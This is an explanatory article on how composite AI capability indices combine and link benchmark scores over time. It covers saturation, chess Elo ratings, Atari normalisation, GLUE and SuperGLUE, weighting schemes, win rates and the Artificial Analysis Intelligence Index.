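# Composite AI capability indices and the linking of old and new benchmarks

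## What benchmark scores can and cannot show over time

A composite AI capability index combines an AI model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models, such as a few hundred exam questions with an answer key or a few dozen programming jobs with automatic checks. Research groups and commercial testing firms publish composite indices partly because each benchmark covers a narrow set of skills and partly because no benchmark stays useful for long. As old tests become too easy, researchers write harder ones, and after a few years the newest and oldest models have no test in common. Linking methods put scores from old and new benchmarks on one scale, so that a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if the two were never tested on the same questions.

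### Floor, ceiling and the curve between them

Most benchmark scores are the percentage of tasks that the model got right. GPQA Diamond, for instance, has 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Experts with doctorates score 65% on it and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to *All evaluations*, a catalogue from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

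Each GPQA Diamond question has four options, so random guessing sets a floor of about 25%. On a benchmark with open answers, where a lucky guess is very unlikely, the floor is zero. A model can still score below chance on GPQA Diamond because Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives no point for an answer in the wrong format, even if it is correct. The ceiling is nominally 100%, but Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below that. A model loses the point if it answers correctly but the answer key is wrong.

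Between floor and ceiling, scores tend to follow an S-curve as models improve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, because the questions differ in difficulty. While even the easy questions are out of reach, a better model scores no higher than a worse one. As most of the questions come within reach, a modest improvement lets a model answer many more correctly, and after that only a few hard ones remain. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how this process changes a benchmark as it ages. Models solve the easy questions first, so a shrinking share of the questions still separates one model from another.

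The S-curve is steeper in the middle when the questions are closer together in difficulty. On a typical curve with a floor of zero, five models equally spaced in capability would score about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The same step in capability adds 38 points in the middle but only 10 at either end. Real scores are messier, but Ho and colleagues report that they roughly follow this shape, both over time and as developers use more computing power for training.

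### Why one benchmark covers only a few years

At the flat ends of the curve, models with very different abilities get nearly the same score. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early language models from OpenAI. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get very high scores on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

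Small differences near the bottom of a benchmark's scale can also mislead. In scores that Epoch AI has collected, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B got 82%. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 got 1% and Llama got 3%, so those scores alone would make Llama look better at math.

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks take one to three years to saturate. GPQA Diamond, which dates from November 2023, fits that estimate. On the *GPQA Diamond* results page of Vals AI, another testing firm, GPT-3.5 scores 31%, barely above chance. One version of GPT-4o reached 54%, o1 73% and GPT-5 86%. By September 2026, the ten best models all scored between 93.2% and 95.5%, a difference of fewer than five questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from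 its index, also in September 2026.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top scores are indistinguishable but far below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and the scores of a new generation of models may spread out again. The definition leaves out human performance, which seems right, because models' scores on GPQA Diamond kept spreading out for another 25 points or so after passing the experts' 65%.

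Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. They treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to keep very large tests from looking too precise. On Vals AI's list for GPQA Diamond, the gap is 1.5 points. The √n rule gives a standard error of 8.4 points and an index of 0.97, well inside the "very high" band. Using all 198 questions reduces the error to 2.3 points and the index to 0.64, which counts as "moderate".

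They found the same sensitivity in their own checks. Switching from √n to n left only 18.3% of benchmarks in the same band, though the order of the benchmarks changed much less (a rank correlation of 0.92). Their headline count, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks with high or very high saturation, therefore depends a good deal on the cutoff. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, reports this level of saturation in 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. The figure for the newer benchmarks is more informative, since it means that many tests become saturated soon after people adopt them.

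Harder tests stay useful for only a little longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions meant to be the last exam of its kind, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Tests made of long practical tasks have the same problem. The research organisation METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks in METR's collection.

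### When models have taken different tests

SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* calls it a mistake to run every model, old and new, on one fixed set of benchmarks, because people design each benchmark to tell apart the models of their own time. On any fixed set, most models from across the years will score at the floor or the ceiling.

Developers also stop reporting old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Indian models do best on those two tests. Saturation is one likely reason for the missing scores, but a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or because the result would look bad.

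A plain average does not work here. The scores below come from Epoch AI's collection. A dash means the collection has no score for that model on that benchmark.

| Model | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B (July 2023) | 70% | – | 70% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 1% | 45.5% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | – | 31% | 31% |

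The averages rank the three models in exactly the wrong order. Llama 2-70B comes first because it was tested only on the easy benchmark, and o1-preview comes last because it was tested only on the hard one. Counting missing scores as zero changes the averages to 35%, 45.5% and 15.5%, but o1-preview is still last. No benchmark has scores for all three models, so the comparison cannot be limited to shared tests.

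Llama 2-70B and o1-preview can be compared through GPT-4, which has scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-4 scored 20 points higher than Llama 2-70B on GSM8K, and o1-preview scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 on OTIS Mock AIME. If a model that does better on competition problems would also do better on word problems, then o1-preview is the strongest of the three and Llama 2-70B the weakest. That assumption is fairly safe within mathematics, but it would be less safe if one benchmark tested chemistry and the other computer programming.

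Linking, or stitching, extends this reasoning to hundreds of models and dozens of benchmarks. The overlap between two benchmarks is the set of models scored on both. Epoch AI's linked scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts the three models at 117, 122 and 135. The table makes their order clear but not the distances between them, because it doesn't show how 20 points on an easy test compare with 30 on a hard one.

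### Ranking today's models and tracking progress over years

People use capability indices to choose among current models and to see how fast AI has improved over several years. Artificial Analysis now has a separate index for each purpose. In October 2026, it launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which it described as a composite of tasks that reflect real-world usage today (Artificial Analysis, 2026). At the same time, it launched a Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. The firm's trends page uses the Progress Index for charts of change over time and the Intelligence Index for charts of current leaders.

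A good ranking needs tests that are still hard for today's best models, so its publisher has to keep replacing them. Artificial Analysis does this quickly. According to the version history in its methodology, none of the nine evaluations in version 5.0 was part of the index in its present form when version 4.0 came out in January 2026. The firm knows that changing the tests makes the index less stable. It held back changes for a while to keep the index stable through several big model launches, then decided in September that it could no longer delay making the index more relevant.

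Changes like these make an index unreliable as a time series. The best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, trailed the overall leader by 3 points in version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and by 12 in version 5. A chart that joined the two versions would show open models suddenly falling further behind because the tests had changed. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, used the index until November 2026. It then switched to Epoch AI's method because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models.

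A scale built to track progress over time is less suited to ranking models from the same period. On the scale estimated by Ho and colleagues, the best available models improved by 0.55 units a year, and the top ten models at the time lay within about 0.2 units of one another. An error of 0.1 units, equal to about ten weeks of progress, would hardly matter to a trend over several years but could change the order of much of the top ten. An overall score may also mislead a buyer with a particular task in mind, since Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score and still be very capable in its own field.

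The clearest evidence that benchmarks can rank models reliably without reliably measuring change over time comes from economics. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated the quality of AI models from their benchmark scores and used it to calculate how fast prices fall for a given quality. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking of the models barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998 where 1 is a perfect match. But the distances between the models did change, and the estimated yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate.

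### Order, distance and ratio

Statisticians classify scales by the comparisons they support. An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the second runner beat the third, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. In degrees Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero point is a convention. A ratio scale, such as one for length or money, also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another.

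A benchmark score is a ratio scale only as a count of correct answers. A model that scores 60% answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 30%, but it is not necessarily twice as capable. Nor is a rise from 30% to 60% necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 60% to 90%. As measures of capability, scores can only rank models, and only when the gap between them is larger than the noise.

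Ranking models requires only the order of their scores, but any claim about the speed of progress compares the gaps between scores, so it needs an interval scale. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 10, 20 and 30 on some index, which makes progress look steady. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps the models in the same order but makes progress appear to speed up. The ranking can't show which series is right. Epoch AI intends the ECI to be an interval scale, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but its zero point has no meaning. Hours of human work and dollars do have a true zero, although a model that can handle tasks twice as long need not be twice as capable.

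People disagree about what kind of number an index should be. Some want a weighted average of chosen benchmarks, with the weights published so that anyone can dispute them. Others prefer a statistical model that uses overlapping scores to estimate how capable each AI model is and how hard each benchmark is. A third group wants a unit from outside the tests, such as the human working time a task takes or the money it is worth. Still others, including the newsletter Interconnects, would publish no single number. Interconnects warns that an average can hide one result far out of line with the rest.

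## Early attempts to follow AI progress across changing tasks

### Chess rating lists

People compared AI systems from different years long before language models existed. Chess was the easiest case because the task stayed the same while the opponents changed. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated chess programs since 1984. Its members play programs against each other at home at tournament speed, usually in 20-game matches. By May 2023 they had collected 162,991 games by 435 computers, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023).

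SSDF borrowed the Elo system from human chess, in which a player with a 200-point advantage should score just under 76%. It tried to test each new program against some old ones as well as its contemporaries. Those games linked the new program's rating to the rest of the list, so programs from different decades could be compared without playing each other. Including old opponents also guarded against tuning, since programmers often prepared openings to beat the main competitors on the market. When SSDF dropped an old machine from the printed list, it kept that machine's games in the calculation to make the ratings more stable. In early 1995 the printed list had 59 computers, but the calculation included games from 136.

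SSDF considered matches between programs more than 400 rating points apart meaningless. With a 400-point gap, the stronger program should score about 91%, so the result, like a score near a benchmark's ceiling, gives little information about the size of the gap. A chain of matches between more closely rated programs can link programs that are much further apart, although every link adds some error.

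Games between programs give only relative ratings. SSDF set the overall level using several hundred games between computers and human tournament players, and had to correct it repeatedly. The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists cuts totaling 180 to 185 points between 1985 and 1989. SSDF cut ratings by another 100 points in 2000 because the top programs' ratings were too high relative to humans'.

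Taking the same number off every rating leaves the gaps between programs unchanged. In a forum post, *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, Tomic (2000) argued that these gaps were too wide, with the top programs rated too high relative to humans and the bottom ones too low. Programs all relied on short-range tactics, so a faster program beat a slower one more regularly than it would beat a varied field of humans. Tomic suggested replacing the 400 in Elo's formula with a number between 200 and 300. With 250, a 76% score would be worth 125 points instead of 200, and ten such steps would add up to 1,250 points instead of 2,000. The post gave no game results to support this. On any linked scale, an error in the unit makes progress look too fast or too slow, whereas an error in the zero point doesn't affect the trend.

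Few games were available to settle the matter. Regan estimates in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that notable human-computer matches over 40 years produced games numbering in the low hundreds, with at most a dozen for any major version of a program. Programs then became too strong for games against humans to help much. The top program in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) was rated 3591, about 700 points above the highest rating any human had reached. If the two scales matched, the best human would score less than 2% against it, and checking that would take a very long match.

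Regan rates players by their moves instead of their results. A strong program, Rybka 3, judges each move, and a statistical model fitted to thousands of human games turns the errors into a rating. For the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, this gives Deep Blue 2850 and Kasparov 2585, with error margins of 190 and 260 points. The method puts humans and computers on one scale even if they never play each other. But it loses resolution somewhere below 3100, because it measures how closely a player's moves resemble Rybka's. Regan finds that progress levels off over time, which may be partly due to this limit.

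Changes in testing conditions also affected the ratings. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that ratings rose by 120 points on average when SSDF switched to faster hardware in 2008. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades, so this rise equaled more than two years of ordinary progress. On another list, CCRL, some late jumps in the top ratings probably came from experiments with the rating method.

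### Atari scores as a percentage of human performance

In the 2010s, researchers began testing AI agents on dozens of Atari 2600 video games. Each game counts points in its own way, so *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) normalized the scores, rescaling each game by a minimum and a maximum so that results could be combined. Later work mostly used random play as 0% and a human player as 100%:

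human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play gets 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent with 60 points scores 202%.

The size of a percentage point depends on the gap between the two reference scores. For Double Dunk, *Atari-5* (2022) lists −18.55 for random play and −16.4 for the human, a gap of 2.15 points, so an agent that scores 0 gets 863%. In Private Eye, the gap is almost 70,000 points, and an agent that scores 10,000 gets only 14%.

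The choice of average can determine which agent ranks higher. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports scores for two agents, Prioritized Replay and Dueling, across 57 games. Prioritized Replay had the higher mean, 434% against 373%, but Dueling had the higher median, 151% against 124%.

An erratum to the same paper shows how much one game can change the mean. The researchers had let their new agent, C51, play Atlantis past the usual 30-minute limit. Applying the limit cut its Atlantis score from 22,824% to 5,199%, which by itself lowered the agent's mean from 1010% to 701% but left its median at 178%.

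But the median ignores much of what happens in the hardest games. As *The Reactor* (2017) points out, an agent that scores nothing in Montezuma's Revenge counts the same as one that scores 2,500, because both are below human level. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) found that in a tenth of the games, every algorithm it compared stayed below 10% of the human score.

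*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) also reported a capped mean, which counts any score above 100% as 100%, so an enormous score in one game can't make up for failure in another.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Capped mean | Games above human (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 5,662% | 2,382% | 89.9% | 51 |
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100% | 57 |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 1,936% | 94.3% | 52 |
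| NGU | 3,422% | 1,360% | 95.1% | 51 |

MuZero ranks first on the mean and the median but last on the capped mean. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider, which alone adds 482 percentage points to its mean, and did no better than random play in Venture. Researchers had adopted the games to test general competence, and the capped mean is the better guide to that. But Agent57 had already reached the maximum capped mean, so *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) measured how much play an agent needed to pass the human score in every game, and cut it from 78 billion frames to 390 million.

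The human reference scores were not very demanding. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used human record scores instead, which makes 100% much harder to reach. But *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still normalizes with human scores from the 2015 paper on DQN, an early Atari agent. Those scores may be a poor measure of what people can do, but keeping them fixed lets researchers compare agents from different years.

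### Grace's survey and the collections of 2017

Chess and Atari each had a stable set of tasks. Grace's survey covered six areas of algorithms research, and in several of them the tasks changed from year to year. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Organisers of the SAT competition changed many of the problems each time. Of 1,294 industrial and handcrafted problems in the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests, only 279 appeared more than once, and 14 of those were in all three.

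Grace measured progress on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive contests and that at least one program had solved. Solution times ranged from under a thousandth of a second to thousands of seconds, so the total time would have depended almost entirely on the slowest problems. Grace instead set the best time for each problem in the earlier contest to 1 and averaged the later times on that scale. The average was 0.65 after two years, or 19% less time per year.

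Even in this careful comparison, the rate of improvement depended on which problems were included. Times fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second, and by 24% for those that had taken more than 100 seconds. Progress could look much faster on hand-picked examples. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva had compiled a set of problems to illustrate fast progress, and the best time on one of them fell from 40.66 seconds in 1994 to 0.02 seconds in 2001, or about 66% a year. For this reason, Grace trusted competitions more than examples chosen afterwards.

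For machine learning, Grace often had only a series of published results. Reported accuracy in parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, was 90% in 1992, 92.0% in 2005, 90.6% in 2007 and 93.2% in 2008. These figures are not directly comparable, so the fall in 2007 doesn't mean that parsers got worse. The PASCAL VOC image recognition contest allowed a better comparison in some years, when entrants' programs also ran on an earlier year's images and could be compared directly on the same test. This method works only until programs score so close to the maximum on the old test that it can no longer show improvement.

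Grace concluded that machine learning was making steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes in its summary of the survey that the field had clearly sped up by 2017. Percentage accuracy was also a flawed unit, as Grace had warned, because a point gained at around 90% accuracy may add more to the usefulness of translation software than a point gained at around 30%.

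Two larger collections appeared in 2017. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gathered published results on many AI problems in an open notebook and plotted them by year, with a line for human performance where it had one. Stanford's AI Index published its first annual report, with similar charts for vision, language and other tasks. It also combined research papers, course enrolment and venture capital into a "vibrancy" index, but that measured activity in the field rather than what AI could do. Both projects kept each benchmark on its own scale, so readers could see progress on each task but could not compare a gain in speech recognition with one in translation, or continue a task's trend line once researchers had moved on to a harder test.

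### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the human line

Language researchers soon faced that last problem. GLUE, released in 2018, averaged scores on nine tests of English understanding. Models passed its human baseline of 87.1 in about a year. In 2019 many of the same researchers released SuperGLUE, which kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and added six others. Models passed its human baseline of 89.8 in January 2021.

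A popular way to show such a sequence is to rescale every benchmark so that human performance is the same horizontal line. In a well-known chart from 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues at the Dynabench project set the first result on each benchmark to −1 and human performance to 0. The AI Index has used a version with human performance at 100%. The charts make it easy to see that newer benchmarks reached the human line sooner. They also invite readers to join the curves into one long trend, which doesn't work even for two tests as closely related as GLUE and SuperGLUE. Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa have scores on both:

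| | GLUE | Share of human score | SuperGLUE | Share of human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | 80.5 | 92.4% | 69.0 | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 88.5 | 101.6% | 84.6 | 94.2% |
| Human baseline | 87.1 | 100% | 89.8 | 100% |

RoBERTa scores above human level on GLUE but below it on SuperGLUE, so the human-level line does not represent the same ability on both tests. If a chart switched from GLUE to SuperGLUE at BERT, the curve would fall by almost 16 percentage points with no change in the model. Raising the whole SuperGLUE curve to close that gap would put RoBERTa at 109.8%, compared with its GLUE score of 101.6%. The step from BERT to RoBERTa is 9.2 percentage points on GLUE and 17.4 on SuperGLUE, so the SuperGLUE curve needs compressing as well as shifting. Two models scored on both tests are just enough to calculate these corrections, and a third would be needed to test them.

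The mismatches are far larger in Atari games. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098.1, the human −4,336.9 and a perfect run −3,272. If random play counts as 0% and the human score as 100%, a perfect run reaches only 108%, while MuZero reached 27,469% in Beam Rider. A curve that climbs far above the human line may only mean that the game allows scores far above the human's.

Most of these collections had too few systems with results on both old and new tasks. One set of staff-scheduling problems in Grace's survey covered 48 benchmarks and 16 algorithms over nine years, but most pairings of algorithm and benchmark had no result. Some tests shared systems, such as BERT and RoBERTa, but the human-line charts had no rule for using them to convert scores on one test into scores on another. Elo's formula provided such a rule for chess, but it only worked between players of the same game. Linking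 different benchmarks also requires an assumption about how a model's score on each one rises with its capability.

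## Averaging chosen benchmarks with stated weights

A weighted average needs no such assumption. The publisher chooses the benchmarks, runs every model on all of them and decides how much each one counts:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are a model's scores, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1.

Anyone who has the scores can check the weighted average with simple arithmetic. Whoever builds the index also has to decide whether programming matters more than medicine, and publishing the weights lets readers see that decision. Equal weights are a decision too, since an equal average of two programming tests and one medical test counts programming twice as much as medicine.

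Readers who disagree with an index's weights can substitute their own. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57. Science makes up a quarter of the index, split 60% to research tasks and 40% to physics problems. Artificial Analysis reports that Opus scores 59% on the research tasks and 61% on the physics problems, while Astra scores 63% and 72%. Astra's physics score comes from a lower effort setting than its overall score. A reader who cares only about science would get 59.8 for Opus and 66.6 for Astra, and would choose Astra. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights.

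Another advantage of averaging scores is that a model's result doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model, as it can under some of the alternatives below.

Choosing the tests is harder than choosing the weights. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier is not well understood. Published weights show how much programming counts, but not whether 132 programming tasks represent programming well.

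### Putting scores in common units

A raw average treats a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on any other. The first Open LLM Leaderboard, which the AI company Hugging Face launched in 2023 to compare open models, used raw scores, as its maintainers confirmed in a forum thread, *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* This favours models that do well on multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone earns points. For version 2 in 2024, which it announced in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, Hugging Face corrected scores for chance:

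corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 25% on a four-option test into 0% and a score of 62.5% into 50%. Epoch AI makes the same correction before it calculates its linked scale.

The correction also changes the weights, because it multiplies every gap between models by 1/(1 − chance). This factor is 2 for a test with two options, 1.33 for one with four and 1 for one with open answers. The correction can also change which tests look hardest. On the new leaderboard, these were MATH Level 5 and MMLU-Pro by raw average, but MATH Level 5 and GPQA after the correction, because most models scored barely better than chance on GPQA.

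Hugging Face gives an example with an open-answer test and a two-option test. Model A scores 0 and 52, and model B scores 10 and 40, so A leads the raw averages by 26 to 25. Hugging Face says that correcting for chance puts B ahead, but this is true only if scores below chance count as zero. The formula turns 52 into 4 and 40 into −20, so A averages 2 and B averages −5. Counting the −20 as zero raises B's average to 5. This rule is sensible if B was merely unlucky, but it is another choice that can change a ranking.

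The chance level used for normalization can be wrong. Hugging Face assumed ten options per question on MMLU-Pro, which gives a chance level of 10%. In another thread, *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that 17% of the questions have only three to nine options. The true chance level is therefore between 10.2% and 14%. At worst, correcting it would lower the normalized score for a raw score of 50% from 44.4 to 41.9, which matters only when models' scores are close.

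Two other methods adjust for how widely the scores on each benchmark are spread:

min-max score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

z-score = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The lowest and highest values can be fixed references, like the scores for random and human play in Atari games, or they can come from the models tested. In the invented example below, they come from the three models in the table.

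| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Raw average | Average min-max score | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 30 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Y | 84 | 38 | 61 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Z | 80 | 10 | 45 | 0 | −1.25 |

Y has the higher raw average because it leads X by 8 points on test 2 and trails by only 6 on test 1. The other two methods rank X first because 6 points is a large gap on a test where the three models score within 10 points of each other. If a weak fourth model is added, scoring 50 on test 1 and 25 on test 2, the range on test 1 grows from 10 points to 40. X's lead there then counts for much less, and Y moves ahead by both methods. Using fixed reference values prevents such reversals, but someone has to choose those values.

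### Win rates, rankings and ratings

HELM, a Stanford project that began in 2022 as the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, had to combine scores that weren't all percentages of correct answers. Its translation test, for instance, measures how closely the output matches a reference text. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) considered it dubious to average such different measures, so in *HELM Lite* they ranked 31 models by mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on each benchmark, averaged over all the benchmarks. Units don't matter because only the order of the models on each benchmark counts. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

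Suppose A beats B on two of three benchmarks. With no other models, A's mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. Then two more models, C and D, join the comparison:

| | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | A, B, C, D |
| Benchmark 2 | A, B, C, D |
| Benchmark 3 | B, C, D, A |

A wins all three of its comparisons on each of the first two benchmarks and none on the third. That is 6 of 9, so its win rate is still 0.67. B wins two comparisons on each of the first two benchmarks and all three on the third. That is 7 of 9, so its win rate is now 0.78. C and D are worse than B on every benchmark, yet adding them puts B ahead of A. No score has changed, and A still beats B on two of the three benchmarks.

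One argument for ranking B first is that B never finishes below second, while A finishes last once, and the two models between them on benchmark 3 suggest that A is far behind there. But counting models is a poor way to measure a gap, because C and D might be near copies of each other, a few points apart. A developer could then change the order of two rivals by releasing several variants of one model, without affecting what either rival can do.

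Other ways of combining rankings have similar problems. One is the Borda count, which averages each model's places. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) notes that it always gives the same order as mean win rate. In the example, B's average place is 1.67 and A's is 2.

Pairwise ratings turn wins into distances. In the Elo system, the ratings R of two players give the chance that A beats B:

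P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each game, Elo raises or lowers a player's rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same curve to calculate expected results but fits all the ratings to all the results at once, so the order of the games doesn't matter. The "games" can be votes by people who compare two models' answers, as on the website Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that such a test can in principle keep up with improving models, since users can bring new questions every day.

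These ratings can reverse in the same way as win rates. If every benchmark comparison in the example counts as a game, Bradley-Terry puts A 120 points ahead of B when only those two are rated. With C and D included, B leads by about 77 points, because its perfect record against them outweighs its losses to A. *HUMAINE*, a ranking based on human judgements, makes the dependence on other models explicit by reporting each model's expected wins against all the others, so the maximum score among 27 models is 26.

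Majority voting avoids this problem, because A beats B on two of the three benchmarks whichever other models are included. But majority results can form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found one in HELM's formal logic results when they compared three models on accuracy, speed and output length. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They searched 57 subjects and found at least one such cycle in 51. These measures often conflict, since accurate models are often slow, so cycles should be rarer among benchmarks that all measure capability.

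In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method based only on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. They show that no method can produce an overall ranking from every possible set of task rankings and also meet three conditions:

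- No single task decides the result.
- A model that is ahead on every task is ahead overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.

Mean win rate fails the third condition. Zhang and Hardt measured how badly by taking the top fifth of the models on each of eleven leaderboards and searching for weaker models whose addition would most change the order of the top ones. On more than half the leaderboards, at least one top model moved by half the length of the list or more.

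The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use more than rankings. Zhang and Hardt therefore tested averages by simulation, replacing part of each task's answer key with random answers. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the mix of noise that changed the overall ranking most. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96. Noise reversed the order of up to 54% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where task rankings differed a lot, but only 11% on GLUE, where they were mostly similar.

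In an average, shrinking the score gaps on a task has the same effect as lowering its weight. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking depends very little on the weights when the tasks agree and a great deal when they don't. The 54% is a worst case, in which a task could lose 99% of its weight. When every task kept at least half of its weight, noise reversed at most 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. This is a good reason to publish weights for a varied set of tests and to check whether modest changes to the weights alter the ranking.

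Gordienko and colleagues reply that Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable set of rankings, and real ones are more orderly. Majority voting works if the models can be placed on a single line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure has one best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on HELM's results for MMLU, and 1,426 had this pattern in all 57 subjects. A publisher can check for the pattern before relying on majority votes, but on these figures it would often be absent.

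The HELM team has since used plain averages too. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models by their mean score on seven benchmarks. The same group compared average scores with estimates from the Rasch model, which infers each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. On one dataset, Civil Comments, the two correlated at 0.99 and ranked the models identically. This is expected because the Rasch model ranks AI models by their number of correct answers when every model answers every question. A more elaborate method is more useful when some scores are missing.

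### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5 of this index, from October 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the weights and says which evaluations have private tasks or answers:

| Category | Evaluation | What models have to do | Tasks | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
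| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Complete office projects and produce files | 91 | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automate work in business software | 657 | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 100 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change code in open-source projects | 132 | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a computer's command line | 66 | 10% | No |
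| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research tasks on a command line | 70 | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without making up answers | 3,000 | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | 10% | No |

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, but other organisations created many of them, including FrontierCode, which comes from the coding company Cognition. Raschka (2026), a machine learning researcher whose gallery of AI models includes the index, notes that a model's page may show an estimated total until the independent evaluation is ready.

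Evaluations with private tasks or answers make up 60% of the index, up from 45% in version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis. Keeping questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning most of the tests. Outsiders can still check the arithmetic, and it holds up for Mistral Large 4. Raschka's figures for the model in the four categories are 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average 26.05, compared with the official total of 26.0.

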